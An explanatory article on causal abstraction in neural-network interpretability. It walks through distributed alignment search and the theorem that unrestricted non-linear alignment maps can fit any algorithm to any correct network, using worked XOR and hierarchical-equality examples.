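# Nonlinear alignment maps and the proof that any network can be matched to any algorithm

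## What it means to match a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory of when a simple causal model faithfully summarises a more detailed one. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which algorithms neural networks run, use it to test their proposals. Anyone with a network's files can read every weight and activation, but those millions of numbers don't explain the network the way a short algorithm would if the network really ran it. To test a proposed algorithm, researchers change something inside the network, make the corresponding change in the algorithm, and check whether the two still give the same output.

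Whether a network matches an algorithm then depends on what "corresponding" means. An algorithm has named variables and a network has lists of activations, so matching them requires a translation, called an alignment map. Most researchers have kept this map simple. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map may be any invertible function, then under fairly mild assumptions a perfect translation exists between any algorithm and any network that compute the same function. How much this undermines the test depends on the test's details.

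### Algorithms and interventions

The standard practice problem is hierarchical equality. The input is four objects, x1 to x4, and the correct output is

(x1 == x2) == (x3 == x4)

which is True if both pairs match or neither does, and False if exactly one does. So (A, A, B, B) gives True, (A, B, C, D) gives True and (A, B, C, C) gives False. Psychologists have long used the task to study relational reasoning. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, took it up for neural networks.

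In this literature an algorithm is a directed acyclic graph, meaning a set of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. Input variables take their values from outside. Every other variable has a rule that computes its value from its parents, the variables whose arrows point to it. To run the algorithm, fill in the inputs and work forward. The obvious algorithm for hierarchical equality has two variables in the middle:

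v1 = (x1 == x2)

v2 = (x3 == x4)

output = (v1 == v2)

Other algorithms also compute the same function. One computes v1 and then does everything else in a single step, without v2. Another copies x1 into its one inner variable and does all the computation in the final step. They all give the right output on every input, so nobody can tell them apart by watching inputs and outputs.

Telling them apart requires intervening on their internal variables. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value instead of the one its rule would compute, then recomputes everything downstream. On the input (A, B, C, C), v1 is False, v2 is True and the output is False. Setting v1 to True makes the output True, even though the four objects haven't changed.

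The forced value can also come from another input. We run the algorithm on a source input and record the value of v1, then run it on a base input with v1 held at that value. This is called an interchange intervention, or a swap for short.

### The general definition

One can intervene on a network in the same way. For a given input, each layer of the network produces a vector of activations, called its hidden state. One can overwrite part of a hidden state with other numbers and let the remaining layers run as usual. How must interventions on the network correspond to interventions on the algorithm for the algorithm to count as a fair description of the network?

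The definition in use goes back to Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, who were writing about causal models in general. One of their examples is an election with 99 voters in three groups and two advertisements that a campaign may or may not run. The detailed model has a variable for every voter. The coarse model has only the vote total of each group and a variable for who won. A function τ (tau) turns any state of the detailed model into a state of the coarse one, here by adding up votes. The coarse model is an abstraction of the detailed model if two routes always end at the same place. One can intervene on the detailed model and translate the result, or translate the intervention and carry it out on the coarse model:

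τ(detailed model after intervention i) = coarse model after intervention τ(i)

Adding up values is valid only when their total is all that affects later steps. If two settings with the same total led to different outcomes, the coarse model would still predict the same outcome for both, and the equation would fail.

Beckers and Halpern expected a special case, constructive abstraction, to be the most useful in practice. It sorts the detailed variables into non-overlapping groups, one for each coarse variable, though some detailed variables may be left out. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) applied the idea to networks, with neurons in place of the voters and the algorithm as the coarse model.

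### One swap by hand

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, built a small network by hand to run exactly the algorithm with v1 and v2, and it is simple enough to follow with a pencil. The objects are three shapes, each of them a pair of numbers:

- pentagon: (0.012, −0.301)
- square: (−0.812, 0.456)
- triangle: (0.682, 0.333)

The first hidden layer has eight neurons. Neurons 1 to 4 hold the difference between x1 and x2, with positive and negative parts in separate neurons, so all four are zero when the shapes match. Neurons 5 to 8 do the same for x3 and x4. Write p for the sum of neurons 1 to 4 and q for the sum of neurons 5 to 8. The later layers compute

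|p − q| − (1 − ε)(p + q)

where ε is a small positive number. The result is positive when exactly one pair matches, and the output is then False. Otherwise the output is True.

In this example, the base input is (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square), the source input is (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle), and the swapped variable is v1, "x1 equals x2". When the algorithm runs on the base, v1 is True and v2 is False, so the output is False. On the source, v1 is False. Using that value in the base run makes both inner variables False, so the output changes to True.

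On the network's side the hidden states are

base: (0, 0, 0, 0, 1.494, 0, 0, 0.123)

source: (0, 0.757, 0.824, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)

In the base run p is 0 and q is 1.617, the formula gives 1.617ε, and the output is False, as it should be. Now copy neurons 1 to 4 from the source:

patched: (0, 0.757, 0.824, 0, 1.494, 0, 0, 0.123)

Here p is 1.581 and q is 1.617. The formula gives 0.036 minus nearly 3.2, which is negative, and the output is True. The network and the algorithm agree on this swap.

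The patched vector is a mixed state, assembled from two different runs. In this network it is also an ordinary hidden state, because the input (square, pentagon, triangle, square) would produce the same eight numbers. This is due to the network's hand-built design. In general, a mixed state may be a vector that no input produces, and the later layers will still turn it into some output.

### Alignment maps

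Trained networks are rarely so tidy. The 2023 paper by Geiger and colleagues illustrates the problem with a small network that correctly computes logical AND for all four pairs of 0/1 inputs. The network has two hidden neurons. Its weights rotate the input by 20 degrees, and the output layer then checks whether the two activations add up to more than 1.8.

Suppose the base is (0, 1), the source is (1, 1), and the first argument is swapped. The algorithm now computes True AND True, so the output should be True. In the network, copying the first neuron gives activations of 0.598 and 0.940. Their sum, 1.54, is below the threshold, so the output is False. Someone who looked only at neurons would conclude that this network does not store its two arguments separately.

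The network does match the algorithm along rotated axes. Undoing the rotation turns the two hidden states into (0, 1) and (1, 1). Replacing the first state's first coordinate with the second's gives (1, 1). Rotating back gives activations of 0.598 and 1.282, which add up to 1.88, and the output is True.

The general recipe replaces the rotation with an alignment map φ (phi), an invertible function that turns a hidden state h into a vector of equally many latent coordinates. There is one such map for each layer. Each algorithm variable assigned to the layer gets a block of the coordinates, and one further block belongs to no variable. To swap a variable v, compute the latent coordinates of the base and of the source, take v's block from the source and everything else from the base, and map back:

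h′ = φ⁻¹(source coordinates for v, base coordinates for the rest)

The remaining layers then run on h′. The map has to be invertible because otherwise its output could not be converted back to a hidden state.

The block without a variable is meant to hold activity with no bearing on behaviour, which is how *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it, but the recipe does not enforce this. In every swap the block keeps its base values, along with any information they carry about the base input.

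### Scoring a map and searching for one

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) covers many swaps, because one successful swap proves little. It is the share of swaps, over many draws of base and source inputs, after which the network gives the same output as the algorithm does under the same swap. If the base and source are always the same input, the swaps change nothing and IIA equals the network's ordinary accuracy. With different inputs, it measures how the network behaves under changes that were not part of its training. Hierarchical equality has two possible outputs, so guessing gives an IIA of about 50%.

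Early work searched for good alignments by brute force, trying one group of neurons after another. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method of the 2023 paper, finds the map by gradient descent. The researcher first picks an algorithm, a layer, and the number of coordinates for each variable. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a variant, Boundless DAS, that learns the number of coordinates. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls the strategy "what-then-where" because the researcher chooses the algorithm first, then searches for where the network might implement it.

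Suppose a training step draws (A, A, B, C) as the base, (D, E, F, F) as the source, and v1 as the variable to swap. The algorithm runs first to produce the training label. Since v1 is False on the source and v2 is False on the base, the output under the swap is True. The network then runs on both inputs up to the chosen layer, and the current map turns the two hidden states into latent coordinates. The source's v1 block replaces the base's, and the inverse map turns the result into a mixed hidden state. The remaining layers turn that state into probabilities for True and False. The loss is the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the label, which is small when the network puts most of its probability on True. Gradient descent carries the error back through the upper layers to the map and adjusts the map's parameters, while the network's own weights stay frozen. The next step draws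 new inputs and may swap v2 instead, or both variables from two different sources.

The result is a claim about the network only because the network is frozen. If its weights could change along with the alignment map, the procedure would train the network to run the algorithm.

Still, the label comes from the algorithm, and the loss compares only final outputs. No step checks separately that the v1 block has one set of values when x1 equals x2 and another set when it does not. Sutter and colleagues point out that in DAS, a map with a low loss counts as sufficient evidence that the algorithm is an abstraction of the network, and the rest of the translation is mostly ignored. In the 2025 paper, Geiger and colleagues specify it by letting the v1 block's values on each input stand for the value that v1 has in the algorithm on that input. If two inputs produced the same block values but different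 values of v1, there would be no consistent translation, and the abstraction would not hold under that alignment.

### Three kinds of map

The searches differ in which functions φ may be, and each choice builds in an assumption about how networks encode information.

The most restrictive choice is the identity map, φ(h) = h. The latent coordinates are then the neurons themselves, and the only remaining choice is which neurons to match with each variable. This suits a network that encodes each variable in its own neurons, as the hand-built one does. The idea that networks tend to encode variables in single neurons is called the privileged bases hypothesis.

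DAS in its original form uses an orthogonal map, φ(h) = Qh, where Q is a matrix that rotates or reflects the space without stretching it. A variable may now be spread over every neuron in the layer, provided it occupies a linear subspace, which is to say a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional analogue through the origin. That is the linear representation hypothesis. It keeps swaps on a short leash. If P is the projection onto the variable's subspace, a few lines of algebra reduce the recipe to

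h′ = h(base) + P(h(source) − h(base))

so a swap can only push the base state along directions in that subspace, by an amount fixed by the difference between the two runs. The same P has to serve for every pair of inputs.

If the alignment map can be any invertible function, the set of hidden states that share a value of v1 may be curved or scattered across the space in pieces, and the location of a mixed state need not have any simple relation to the two states it came from. Sutter and colleagues call the corresponding assumption, that information may lie in arbitrary non-linear subspaces, the non-linear representation hypothesis.

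These families are nested, since picking out neurons is a special case of an orthogonal map, which is a special case of an invertible function. Moving to a larger family therefore cannot lower the best IIA available on a given set of swaps, whatever the network computes.

The definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity, and Beckers and Halpern put no such condition on τ. The 2023 paper defines the swap for any invertible function, then narrows the discussion to rotations. It notes that non-linear maps would also work if they were invertible and differentiable, but would be harder to implement efficiently. In the 2025 paper, Geiger and colleagues argue that the theory should not assume the linear representation hypothesis. The framework therefore permits an unrestricted map, which is a natural choice for anyone who doubts that networks store everything linearly.

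### Which interventions count

Beckers and Halpern define a strong abstraction as one that holds for every intervention on the algorithm and every low-level intervention that τ translates into one of these. For a network, the set of such low-level interventions is enormous. In the hand-built example, an intervention could set neurons 1 to 4 to any four real numbers, and one would need to know what each combination means and whether the later layers treat it accordingly.

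Practitioners test much less. They use only values that actual runs produce, either directly from some input or from a run that itself contains such a swap. Sutter and colleagues call these interventions input-restricted. With three shapes, neurons 1 to 4 have only seven possible settings: all zeros, and one for each ordered pair of different shapes. The full check of the hand-built network covers 81 inputs, 81² or 6,561 combinations of base and source for a swap of one variable, and 81³ or 531,441 for a swap of both. The network passes all of them. The check does not cover settings of neurons 1 to 4 that no run produces, such as (5, 5, 5, 5).

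A perfect IIA means agreement under all interchange interventions. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* interprets it as agreement under all possible interventions, which overstates the range of interventions on the network. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues concerns the weaker, input-restricted notion because that is what DAS experiments test.

Beckers and Halpern had already warned that allowing only a few interventions places very few constraints on the high-level model. They describe two unrelated causal models and permit only the empty intervention (leave everything alone) and a single input setting. They show that each model then qualifies as an exact transformation of the other, under a looser definition that was current at the time. They responded with stricter definitions, ending with strong abstraction. Input-restricted testing relaxes some of that strictness because nobody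 can try every real-valued vector. It is still far from their extreme case, since half a million swaps impose many constraints on a network with eight neurons in its first layer.

Whether passing the swap test is enough depends on how much freedom the alignment map has. The identity map leaves almost nothing to adjust, so a wrong algorithm will usually get a poor score. A rotation of a 16-neuron layer has more freedom, but it is still limited to 120 adjustable angles. An arbitrary invertible function has no fixed number of parameters, and the swaps test it only at the hidden states that inputs produce and at the mixed states made from them. Suppose training such a map for the algorithm with v1 and v2 gives an IIA close to 100%. If an equally good map exists for the algorithm that never computes v2, is the score evidence for either algorithm?

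## How an unrestricted map is built to fit any algorithm

A network with four possible inputs and a single hidden layer of two neurons is enough to show how two different algorithms can both get a perfect score. Its task is XOR ("exclusive or"), which takes two bits a and b and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The network outputs 1 if its first hidden activation is positive, and 0 otherwise.

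| Number | Input (a, b) | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 00 | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| 2 | 01 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 3 | 10 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| 4 | 11 | (−1, 1) | 0 |

So the first activation already settles the answer, and the second is a copy of a.

Here are two algorithms for the same task, each with one inner variable v:

Algorithm 1: v = a, output = v XOR b

Algorithm 2: v = (a AND b), output = (a OR b) AND NOT v

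Both algorithms are correct on all four inputs, but they behave differently under swaps. When the source is 10 and the base is 01, Algorithm 1 takes v = 1 from the source and b = 1 from the base, so it outputs 1 XOR 1, which is 0. Algorithm 2 takes v = 0 from the source and (a OR b) = 1 from the base, so it outputs 1. A single mixed state can't produce both outputs, so no single alignment map satisfies both algorithms, though each may have its own.

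### Two maps for one network

The map sends the i-th of the four hidden states that inputs produce to the latent coordinates (i, i). For example, the hidden state for input 10 goes to (3, 3). The construction assigns the first latent coordinate to v and leaves the second unassigned. A swap takes v's coordinate from the source and the other one from the base, so source i and base j give the latent vector (i, j).

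When i equals j, this is an ordinary run. The other 12 vectors, such as (3, 2), don't correspond to any of the four hidden states, and nothing so far determines which hidden states they should map back to. The map only has to be invertible, so we can send these 12 vectors to any 12 distinct points of the plane other than the four ordinary hidden states.

To choose the points, work out what the algorithm outputs under each swap, and put the mixed state on the side of the plane where the network gives that output:

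φ⁻¹(i, j) = (2, 4i + j − 14) if the algorithm outputs 1

φ⁻¹(i, j) = (−2, 4i + j − 14) if the algorithm outputs 0

The second number only keeps the points apart, so many other formulas would also work. The full list of placements is short enough to write out.

| Source | Base | Latent vector | Algorithm 1: output, mixed state | Algorithm 2: output, mixed state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 01 | (1, 2) | 1, (2, −8) | 1, (2, −8) |
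| 00 | 10 | (1, 3) | 0, (−2, −7) | 1, (2, −7) |
| 00 | 11 | (1, 4) | 1, (2, −6) | 1, (2, −6) |
| 01 | 00 | (2, 1) | 0, (−2, −5) | 0, (−2, −5) |
| 01 | 10 | (2, 3) | 0, (−2, −3) | 1, (2, −3) |
| 01 | 11 | (2, 4) | 1, (2, −2) | 1, (2, −2) |
| 10 | 00 | (3, 1) | 1, (2, −1) | 0, (−2, −1) |
| 10 | 01 | (3, 2) | 0, (−2, 0) | 1, (2, 0) |
| 10 | 11 | (3, 4) | 0, (−2, 2) | 1, (2, 2) |
| 11 | 00 | (4, 1) | 1, (2, 3) | 0, (−2, 3) |
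| 11 | 01 | (4, 2) | 0, (−2, 4) | 0, (−2, 4) |
| 11 | 10 | (4, 3) | 1, (2, 5) | 0, (−2, 5) |

With source 10 and base 01, the same swap produces (3, 2). Under the map for Algorithm 1, this vector turns back into (−2, 0). Because the first activation is negative, the network outputs 0, as Algorithm 1 does. Under the map for Algorithm 2, the vector turns into (2, 0), and the network outputs 1, as Algorithm 2 does. The algorithms disagree on 7 of the 12 mixed cases, and the two maps place the mixed state differently in exactly those 7. Each algorithm gets an IIA of 100% over all 16 combinations of source and base, with the same network weights for both.

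These maps also meet a requirement that DAS does not check, which is that each value of v's coordinate should always translate to the same value of v. For Algorithm 1, the values 1 and 2 mean v = 0, while 3 and 4 mean v = 1. For Algorithm 2, the values 1, 2 and 3 mean v = 0, and 4 means v = 1. Such a translation always exists here because v's coordinate identifies the whole input, and the input determines every variable of every algorithm.

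An orthogonal map could not achieve this. Suppose it assigns one coordinate to v. For source 10 and base 01, the hidden states are (1, 1) and (1, 0), which differ by (0, 1). The swap projects that difference onto some line and adds the result to the base state. The first component of the projection is at most 1/2 in absolute value, so the first activation stays at 1/2 or above. The network therefore outputs 1 for every rotation, but matching Algorithm 1 requires a 0. The same problem arises for Algorithm 2 with source 00 and base 11, where the network always outputs 0 but a match requires a 1. Across all angles, the best possible score is 10 out of 16 for Algorithm 1 and 13 out of 16 for Algorithm 2.

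Unrestricted maps can match this network to many more than two algorithms. For example, an algorithm can store the number of the whole input in v, then read its output from a table with a row for each value of v and a column for each input. The four diagonal entries must be the XOR answers for the algorithm to be correct without interventions. The other 12 entries can each be 0 or 1, which makes 2¹² = 4,096 algorithms. They all compute XOR, but any two differ on at least one swap, and each gets an IIA of 100% on this network under its own map.

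### The theorem

Sutter and colleagues proved that the same recipe works for networks with many layers, algorithms with many variables, and even infinitely many inputs. Their Theorem 1 rests on five assumptions:

- Countable inputs: one can list the possible inputs as first, second, third and so on, even if the list never ends.
- Input-injectivity: in every layer, different inputs give different hidden states.
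- Output-surjectivity: from every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that makes it strictly more probable than all the others.
- Matching order: the network has enough layers and neurons to give every variable of the algorithm its own neuron, with parents in earlier layers than their children and at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- Correctness: the network gives the right output on every input.

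Under these assumptions, any algorithm for the task is what Sutter and colleagues call an input-restricted distributed abstraction of the network. This means that there are alignment maps, and a consistent way to translate coordinates into the variables' values, that make the network and the algorithm agree on every input-restricted intervention. This result does not establish how well real networks satisfy the assumptions.

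The definition fixes the translation at both ends of the network. The translation is the identity at the input layer and picks the most probable class at the output. Relabelling the outputs therefore can't turn a bad match into a good one, so all the fitting has to happen in the hidden layers.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses the theorem as part of an old philosophical worry that, on some accounts of implementing a computation, nearly everything implements nearly everything. According to the paper, if the translations are completely unconstrained, then under minimal conditions "every neural network implements every algorithm". Sutter and colleagues use a similar phrase in their abstract. The phrase is too broad if read literally, because the correctness assumption requires the network and the algorithm to agree already on every ordinary input.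 The theorem therefore does not turn a network for XOR into an implementation of AND. It applies to the choice between algorithms that compute the same function, which is the choice interventions were supposed to settle.

Two algorithms for hierarchical equality can give different outputs under the same intervention, as they do with the base (A, A, C, C) and the source (B, B, C, C). An algorithm that stores v1, "x1 equals x2", takes the value True from the source, and its output stays True. An algorithm that stores a copy of x1 takes B from the source, compares it with the A in second place, and outputs False. If the set of objects is finite, any network that meets the other four assumptions has a perfect map for each of these algorithms, and another for the algorithm that computes both v1 and v2. The existence of a perfect map is therefore not, by itself, evidence for one of these algorithms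 over the others.

### What has to hold at every layer

Sutter and colleagues build the maps one layer at a time, starting from the input. This is a proof by induction: they show that certain properties hold at the input layer, and that if they hold at one layer, the next layer's map can preserve them. There are three such properties, and they have to hold for every input and every combination of swaps made so far:

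- Reading: the coordinate assigned to a variable determines that variable's value in the algorithm.
- Memory: the unassigned coordinates determine the values of all variables from earlier layers.
- Output: running the remaining layers of the network gives the algorithm's output.

In the XOR network, the first latent coordinate handles reading because it identifies the input that v came from. The second handles memory because it identifies the base input, and hence the bits that the algorithm's last step needs. The placement of the 12 mixed states handles the output.

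A swap in a layer preserves that layer's reading and memory properties. It replaces the value in v's coordinate with one that the coordinate had in another run, so the existing translation still applies, and it leaves the unassigned coordinates unchanged. The proof relies on the interventions being input-restricted, because the translation has no entry for a value that no run produces, such as 2.5 in the XOR network.

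At the input layer, reading is immediate because the coordinates are the input itself, and there are no earlier variables to remember. The output property holds because there has been no intervention yet, so the algorithm outputs the correct answer, and the network is assumed to do the same. The agreement of all later layers on ordinary inputs follows from this step.

Many layers of a large network will have no variable assigned to them, and for these the identity map is enough. No swap takes place in such a layer, so the network's final output is the same as it would have been from the layer below. Because the layer is injective, different hidden states in the layer below lead to different hidden states here, so all the earlier information is still present, though perhaps in a very inconvenient form.

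### Numbering the hidden states

For a layer with variables, the construction starts with every hidden state that can reach it from the layer below, whether in an ordinary run or in a run with swaps in earlier layers. This set is countable because the inputs are countable by assumption, each swap is specified by a base and finitely many sources, and a countable set has only countably many finite selections. The set stays countable with more layers because the argument is repeated only finitely many times.

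The alignment map must then give these hidden states latent coordinates such that no two states share a value in any coordinate, so each coordinate alone identifies the whole hidden state. One way to do this is to assign the n-th state the vector (n, n, …, n), as in the XOR example. There are always enough distinct values, because a coordinate can take any real value and there are more real numbers than can fit into a list.

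Reading then works through a chain of look-ups. Suppose someone wants to know the value of v and can see only v's coordinate:

1. The coordinate identifies the hidden state in this layer.
2. By injectivity, the hidden state identifies the one in the layer below.
3. By the reading and memory properties of that layer, its latent coordinates give the values of all earlier variables.
4. v's parents are among those variables, so its rule gives the value of v.

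Step 4 uses the matching-order assumption, which puts parents in earlier layers than their children. The chain doesn't require the network to compute v at this layer or anywhere else. If v is a copy of x1, the coordinate "contains" x1 only in the sense that it identifies the input, which includes x1.

The memory property follows in the same way, since an unassigned coordinate also identifies the whole hidden state. Every layer therefore needs an unassigned coordinate. If v took up both latent coordinates in the XOR network, a swap would replace the base's entire hidden state with the source's under any map, and the network would output the XOR of the source. Algorithm 1 uses the bit b from the base, which the swap would have erased, so the network and the algorithm would agree on only 8 of the 16 combinations.

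### Placing the mixed states

So far the map covers only hidden states computed from the previous layer. Swaps in the current layer recombine the latent coordinates of these states into new vectors, and each new vector needs its own hidden state. In a small task with 81 inputs, two variables in the first hidden layer and a different hidden state for each input, all but 81 of the 531,441 latent vectors combine coordinates from different inputs.

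Each mixed vector determines the algorithm's output. Its assigned coordinates give the values of this layer's variables, including any that came from a source, and its unassigned coordinates give the values of all earlier variables in the base run. The algorithm can compute everything later from these values. For each mixed vector, one therefore computes the algorithm's output and picks an unused hidden state from which the network gives the same output. This is the only step that deals with swaps in the current layer, and the output property holds for them because the hidden states are chosen to satisfy it.

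Output-surjectivity guarantees at least one hidden state for each output. One would not be enough, because millions of mixed vectors may need the same output, and an ordinary run may already use the only suitable state. Sutter and colleagues use continuity to show that each output has uncountably many suitable states. Continuity is not one of their five listed assumptions, but it holds for standard networks.

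Suppose that from some hidden state the network gives the desired output a probability of 0.7 and the runner-up 0.2. If every probability changes by less than 0.25, half the gap between the top two, the desired output stays above 0.45 and every other output stays below it. Because the network is continuous, a small enough change to the hidden state changes every probability by less than that, so all the hidden states in some ball around the original give the same output. The assumption has to require a strict winner, because at an exact tie an arbitrarily small change could make another output the most probable.

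A ball in real space contains uncountably many points, more than even an infinite list can hold. The hidden states already in use can be listed, so removing them from the ball still leaves uncountably many points. The mixed vectors can also be listed, so we can assign each in turn a hidden state that is not yet in use. With uncountably many inputs, this argument would fail because the states already in use might fill the ball.

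In the XOR network, the suitable region is much larger than a ball. The output is 1 wherever the first activation is positive and 0 everywhere else, so each output has half the plane available for a dozen mixed states.

### A second layer

Adding a layer to the XOR network shows how the properties carry over. Let the new layer simply copy the two activations of the layer below, and let the output again depend on whether the first activation is positive. Split Algorithm 1 into two steps:

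v = a

w = v XOR b

output = w

The variable v belongs to the first hidden layer, where the map for Algorithm 1 still works. The second layer, which holds w, now receives 16 different hidden states, four ordinary and 12 mixed. The map for this layer numbers them from 1 to 16 with n = 4(i − 1) + j and sends the n-th to (n, n), with the first coordinate assigned to w.

Suppose w's coordinate is 10. This corresponds to i = 3 and j = 2, so v came from input 10 and b from input 01. v and b are both 1, and w is 0. We can recover i and j from the hidden state (−2, 0) because its second activation is 4i + j − 14 = 0, and among the numbers 1 to 4 only i = 3 and j = 2 satisfy that. The second term in the placement formula carries this information to the next layer.

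We now use that run as the source for a swap of w, and an ordinary run on 01 as the base. The base has number 6, so the latent vector is (10, 6). The algorithm normally outputs 1 on the base, but it outputs 0 when w is forced to 0. We therefore map (10, 6) back to a hidden state with a negative first activation, such as (−3, 166), where 166 is 16 × 10 + 6, and the network outputs 0. This layer has 256 latent vectors, 240 of them mixed, and the same rule assigns each one a hidden state with 3 or −3 as the first activation. If a third layer had a variable too, it would have 65,536 latent vectors, which is many more but still a finite number that can be listed.

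The example also exposes a small gap in the argument. Strictly, input-injectivity guarantees only that different *inputs* give different hidden states. The proof also needs later layers to keep mixed states distinct, and some of these may not arise from any input. The copying layer does this trivially, but a layer that flattened part of the space might merge two of them. Because the network is continuous and has more than one possible output, the hidden states that give a particular output lead to uncountably many different states in the last hidden layer. One can therefore choose mixed states that stay distinct through the last hidden layer, which closes the gap.

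### Completing the map

An alignment map must be an invertible function on the whole space, but the construction so far covers only the hidden states that some run produces. In the one-layer XOR example with Algorithm 1, it maps 16 hidden states to the 16 latent vectors from (1, 1) to (4, 4). All other points of the plane still need destinations, and no two points may share one.

Leaving all the other points where they are nearly always causes collisions. The point (3, 3), for instance, is not one of the 16 hidden states, but it can't stay where it is because the hidden state for input 10 already goes there.

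Sutter and colleagues resolve these collisions by following the map backwards. From (3, 3), the inverse leads to (1, 1), the hidden state for input 10. This is also the latent vector for input 00, so they apply the inverse again and reach (−1, 0). That point is not a latent vector, so nothing maps to it yet, and they send (3, 3) there. Repeating this for every latent vector that isn't also one of the 16 hidden states completes the map. The resulting function moves 30 points and leaves the rest of the plane unchanged.

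With infinitely many states, the procedure might never stop. For example, a one-dimensional layer could have hidden states 1, 2, 3 and so on, with a map that sends each n to n − 1. The latent vectors are then 0, 1, 2 and so on. Starting from 0 and following the inverse leads to 1, then 2, then 3, without ever leaving the latent vectors. The theorem still holds because it doesn't depend on this procedure. Removing a countable set from the space leaves a set of the same infinite size as the whole space, so the points outside the hidden states can always be paired one-to-one with the points outside the latent vectors in some other way.

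A function that jumps at 30 isolated points is nothing like the maps that researchers train with gradient descent, but requiring smoothness doesn't rule out the construction when there are finitely many inputs. In a space of two or more dimensions, a smooth invertible function with a smooth inverse can carry any finite set of points to any other set of the same size, with each point going to its own chosen target. Such a function can therefore map the 16 hidden states of the XOR network to their 16 latent vectors for either algorithm. Smoothness alone doesn't limit how sharply the function may have to bend between those points.

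### Where the algorithm's answers enter

Building the map requires the algorithm's outputs. To place a mixed state, one runs the algorithm on the corresponding swap, then finds a hidden state that makes the network produce the same output. This guarantees that the network agrees with the algorithm on that swap. Replacing the algorithm changes the outputs, and therefore the placements, but leaves the network unchanged.

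DAS also trains on the algorithm's answers, but it must find its map within a family of functions with a limited number of parameters, using a limited sample of swaps. Researchers then score the map on swaps outside that sample. These limits don't apply to the construction in the proof, which has access to every hidden state that can occur, the network's output from any point in the space, and the algorithm's answer to every possible swap. Sutter and colleagues describe it as "a form of extreme overfitting". They add that the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

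For the mixed states of the XOR example, the placements use only one fact about the network: it outputs 1 if the first activation is positive and 0 otherwise. The formula would also work for another network with the same output rule and the same four ordinary hidden states, however that network computes them. Which algorithm the map fits depends entirely on the column of answers someone feeds into the formula.

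## The five assumptions, and what happens when one fails

The theorem guarantees a perfect map only if all five assumptions hold. The whole construction fails without some of them, while violating others affects only a few swaps.

### Countable inputs

Text satisfies this assumption. A finite vocabulary gives finitely many strings of each length, so one can list all strings of length one, then all of length two, and so on. Images of a fixed resolution also satisfy it, because each colour channel of a pixel takes a whole-number value from 0 to 255. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that other networks may violate the assumption, and the network in their main experiments does. In their version of hierarchical equality, each object is a vector of four real numbers between −0.5 and 0.5. An input contains four objects, or 16 real numbers, and no list can contain all such inputs.

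Real-valued inputs can make the theorem false. Suppose a network takes any two real numbers a and b, copies them into a hidden layer of two neurons, and outputs 1 if a is greater than b. Suppose also that an algorithm copies the whole input (a, b) into a variable v. Its last step gives the correct answer if v matches the input, and otherwise gives the opposite of the correct answer for v. Without interventions, v always matches the input, so the algorithm is always right.

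No map can match this algorithm to the network. Since v differs between any two inputs, its latent coordinate must differ too. After a swap, the mixed state is a point in the plane, and every such point is the ordinary hidden state of some input. That input has the same v coordinate as the source, so it must be the source. The network therefore gives the source's answer, but the algorithm gives the opposite.

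The problem is that this layer has no unused hidden states in which to put the mixed ones. The first hidden layer of Sutter and colleagues' network does have some. It multiplies the input by a 16 × 16 matrix, so the ordinary hidden states fill a slanted box and leave the rest of the space free. A single real coordinate has as many possible values as a 16-dimensional box has points, so every hidden state can still have its own value in each coordinate. If each output has the strictly highest score at some point outside the box, the construction works at this layer even though there are uncountably many inputs.

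Computers store numbers with finite precision, so the inputs are always countable, but the number of hidden states is also finite. A layer of 16 neurons with 32 bits each has at most 2⁵¹² states, or about 10¹⁵⁴. For one variable and n inputs, the construction needs n² states, one for each combination of source and base. A million inputs need only 10¹². But there are about two billion 32-bit numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, so hierarchical equality has roughly 10¹⁴⁹ possible inputs, and covering them all would take about 10²⁹⁸ states, more than the layer has. A single coordinate reaches its limit much earlier, because 32 bits can distinguish only about 4.3 billion inputs. A map that uses fewer states, because it doesn't identify the whole input in every coordinate, might still exist, depending on the network and algorithm.

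### Input-injectivity

Sutter and colleagues state this assumption in two ways. In their main text, the function from the input to each layer must be injective, meaning that no two inputs produce the same hidden state at that layer. In the appendix, the function from each layer to the next must be injective. The appendix version is far stronger because it covers every possible vector, including those no input produces.

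Most networks violate the appendix version. ReLU, a common activation function, replaces every negative activation with zero, so (−1, 2) and (−3, 2) both become (0, 2). Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, use layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their spread, so (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) give essentially the same result. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) similarly describes transformers as not invertible on arbitrary vectors but invertible in an input-restricted sense. The theorem requires something between the two versions, because mixed states also have to stay distinct.

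Sutter and colleagues prove the main-text version for transformers with random weights. A transformer has one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), and each block adds something to that vector instead of replacing it. If a block adds m to a vector h and m′ to a different vector h′ at the same position, a collision would mean that h + m = h′ + m′.

If m and m′ are equal, the sums differ because h and h′ differ. If m and m′ are different, a collision requires the differences to cancel exactly. The block computes m by multiplying an inner vector by a weight matrix, so the two inner vectors must differ in at least one entry. Now fix all the weights except one that multiplies this entry. The condition for a collision becomes

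weight × (difference in that entry) = a fixed number

and only one value of the weight satisfies it. If the difference is 0.5 and the fixed number is 0.2, the weight has to be exactly 0.4. A weight drawn from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, has probability zero of taking any particular value. There are only countably many pairs of inputs, and countably many events of probability zero still add up to zero. Different inputs therefore have different hidden states in every layer almost surely, which means with probability one.

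This proof doesn't account for rounding. It applies only to hidden states that don't depend on the weights still to be drawn. Mixed states don't qualify, because their construction depends on what the later layers do with them. The proof covers only untrained networks, since training adjusts all the weights together in response to data.

### Injectivity after training

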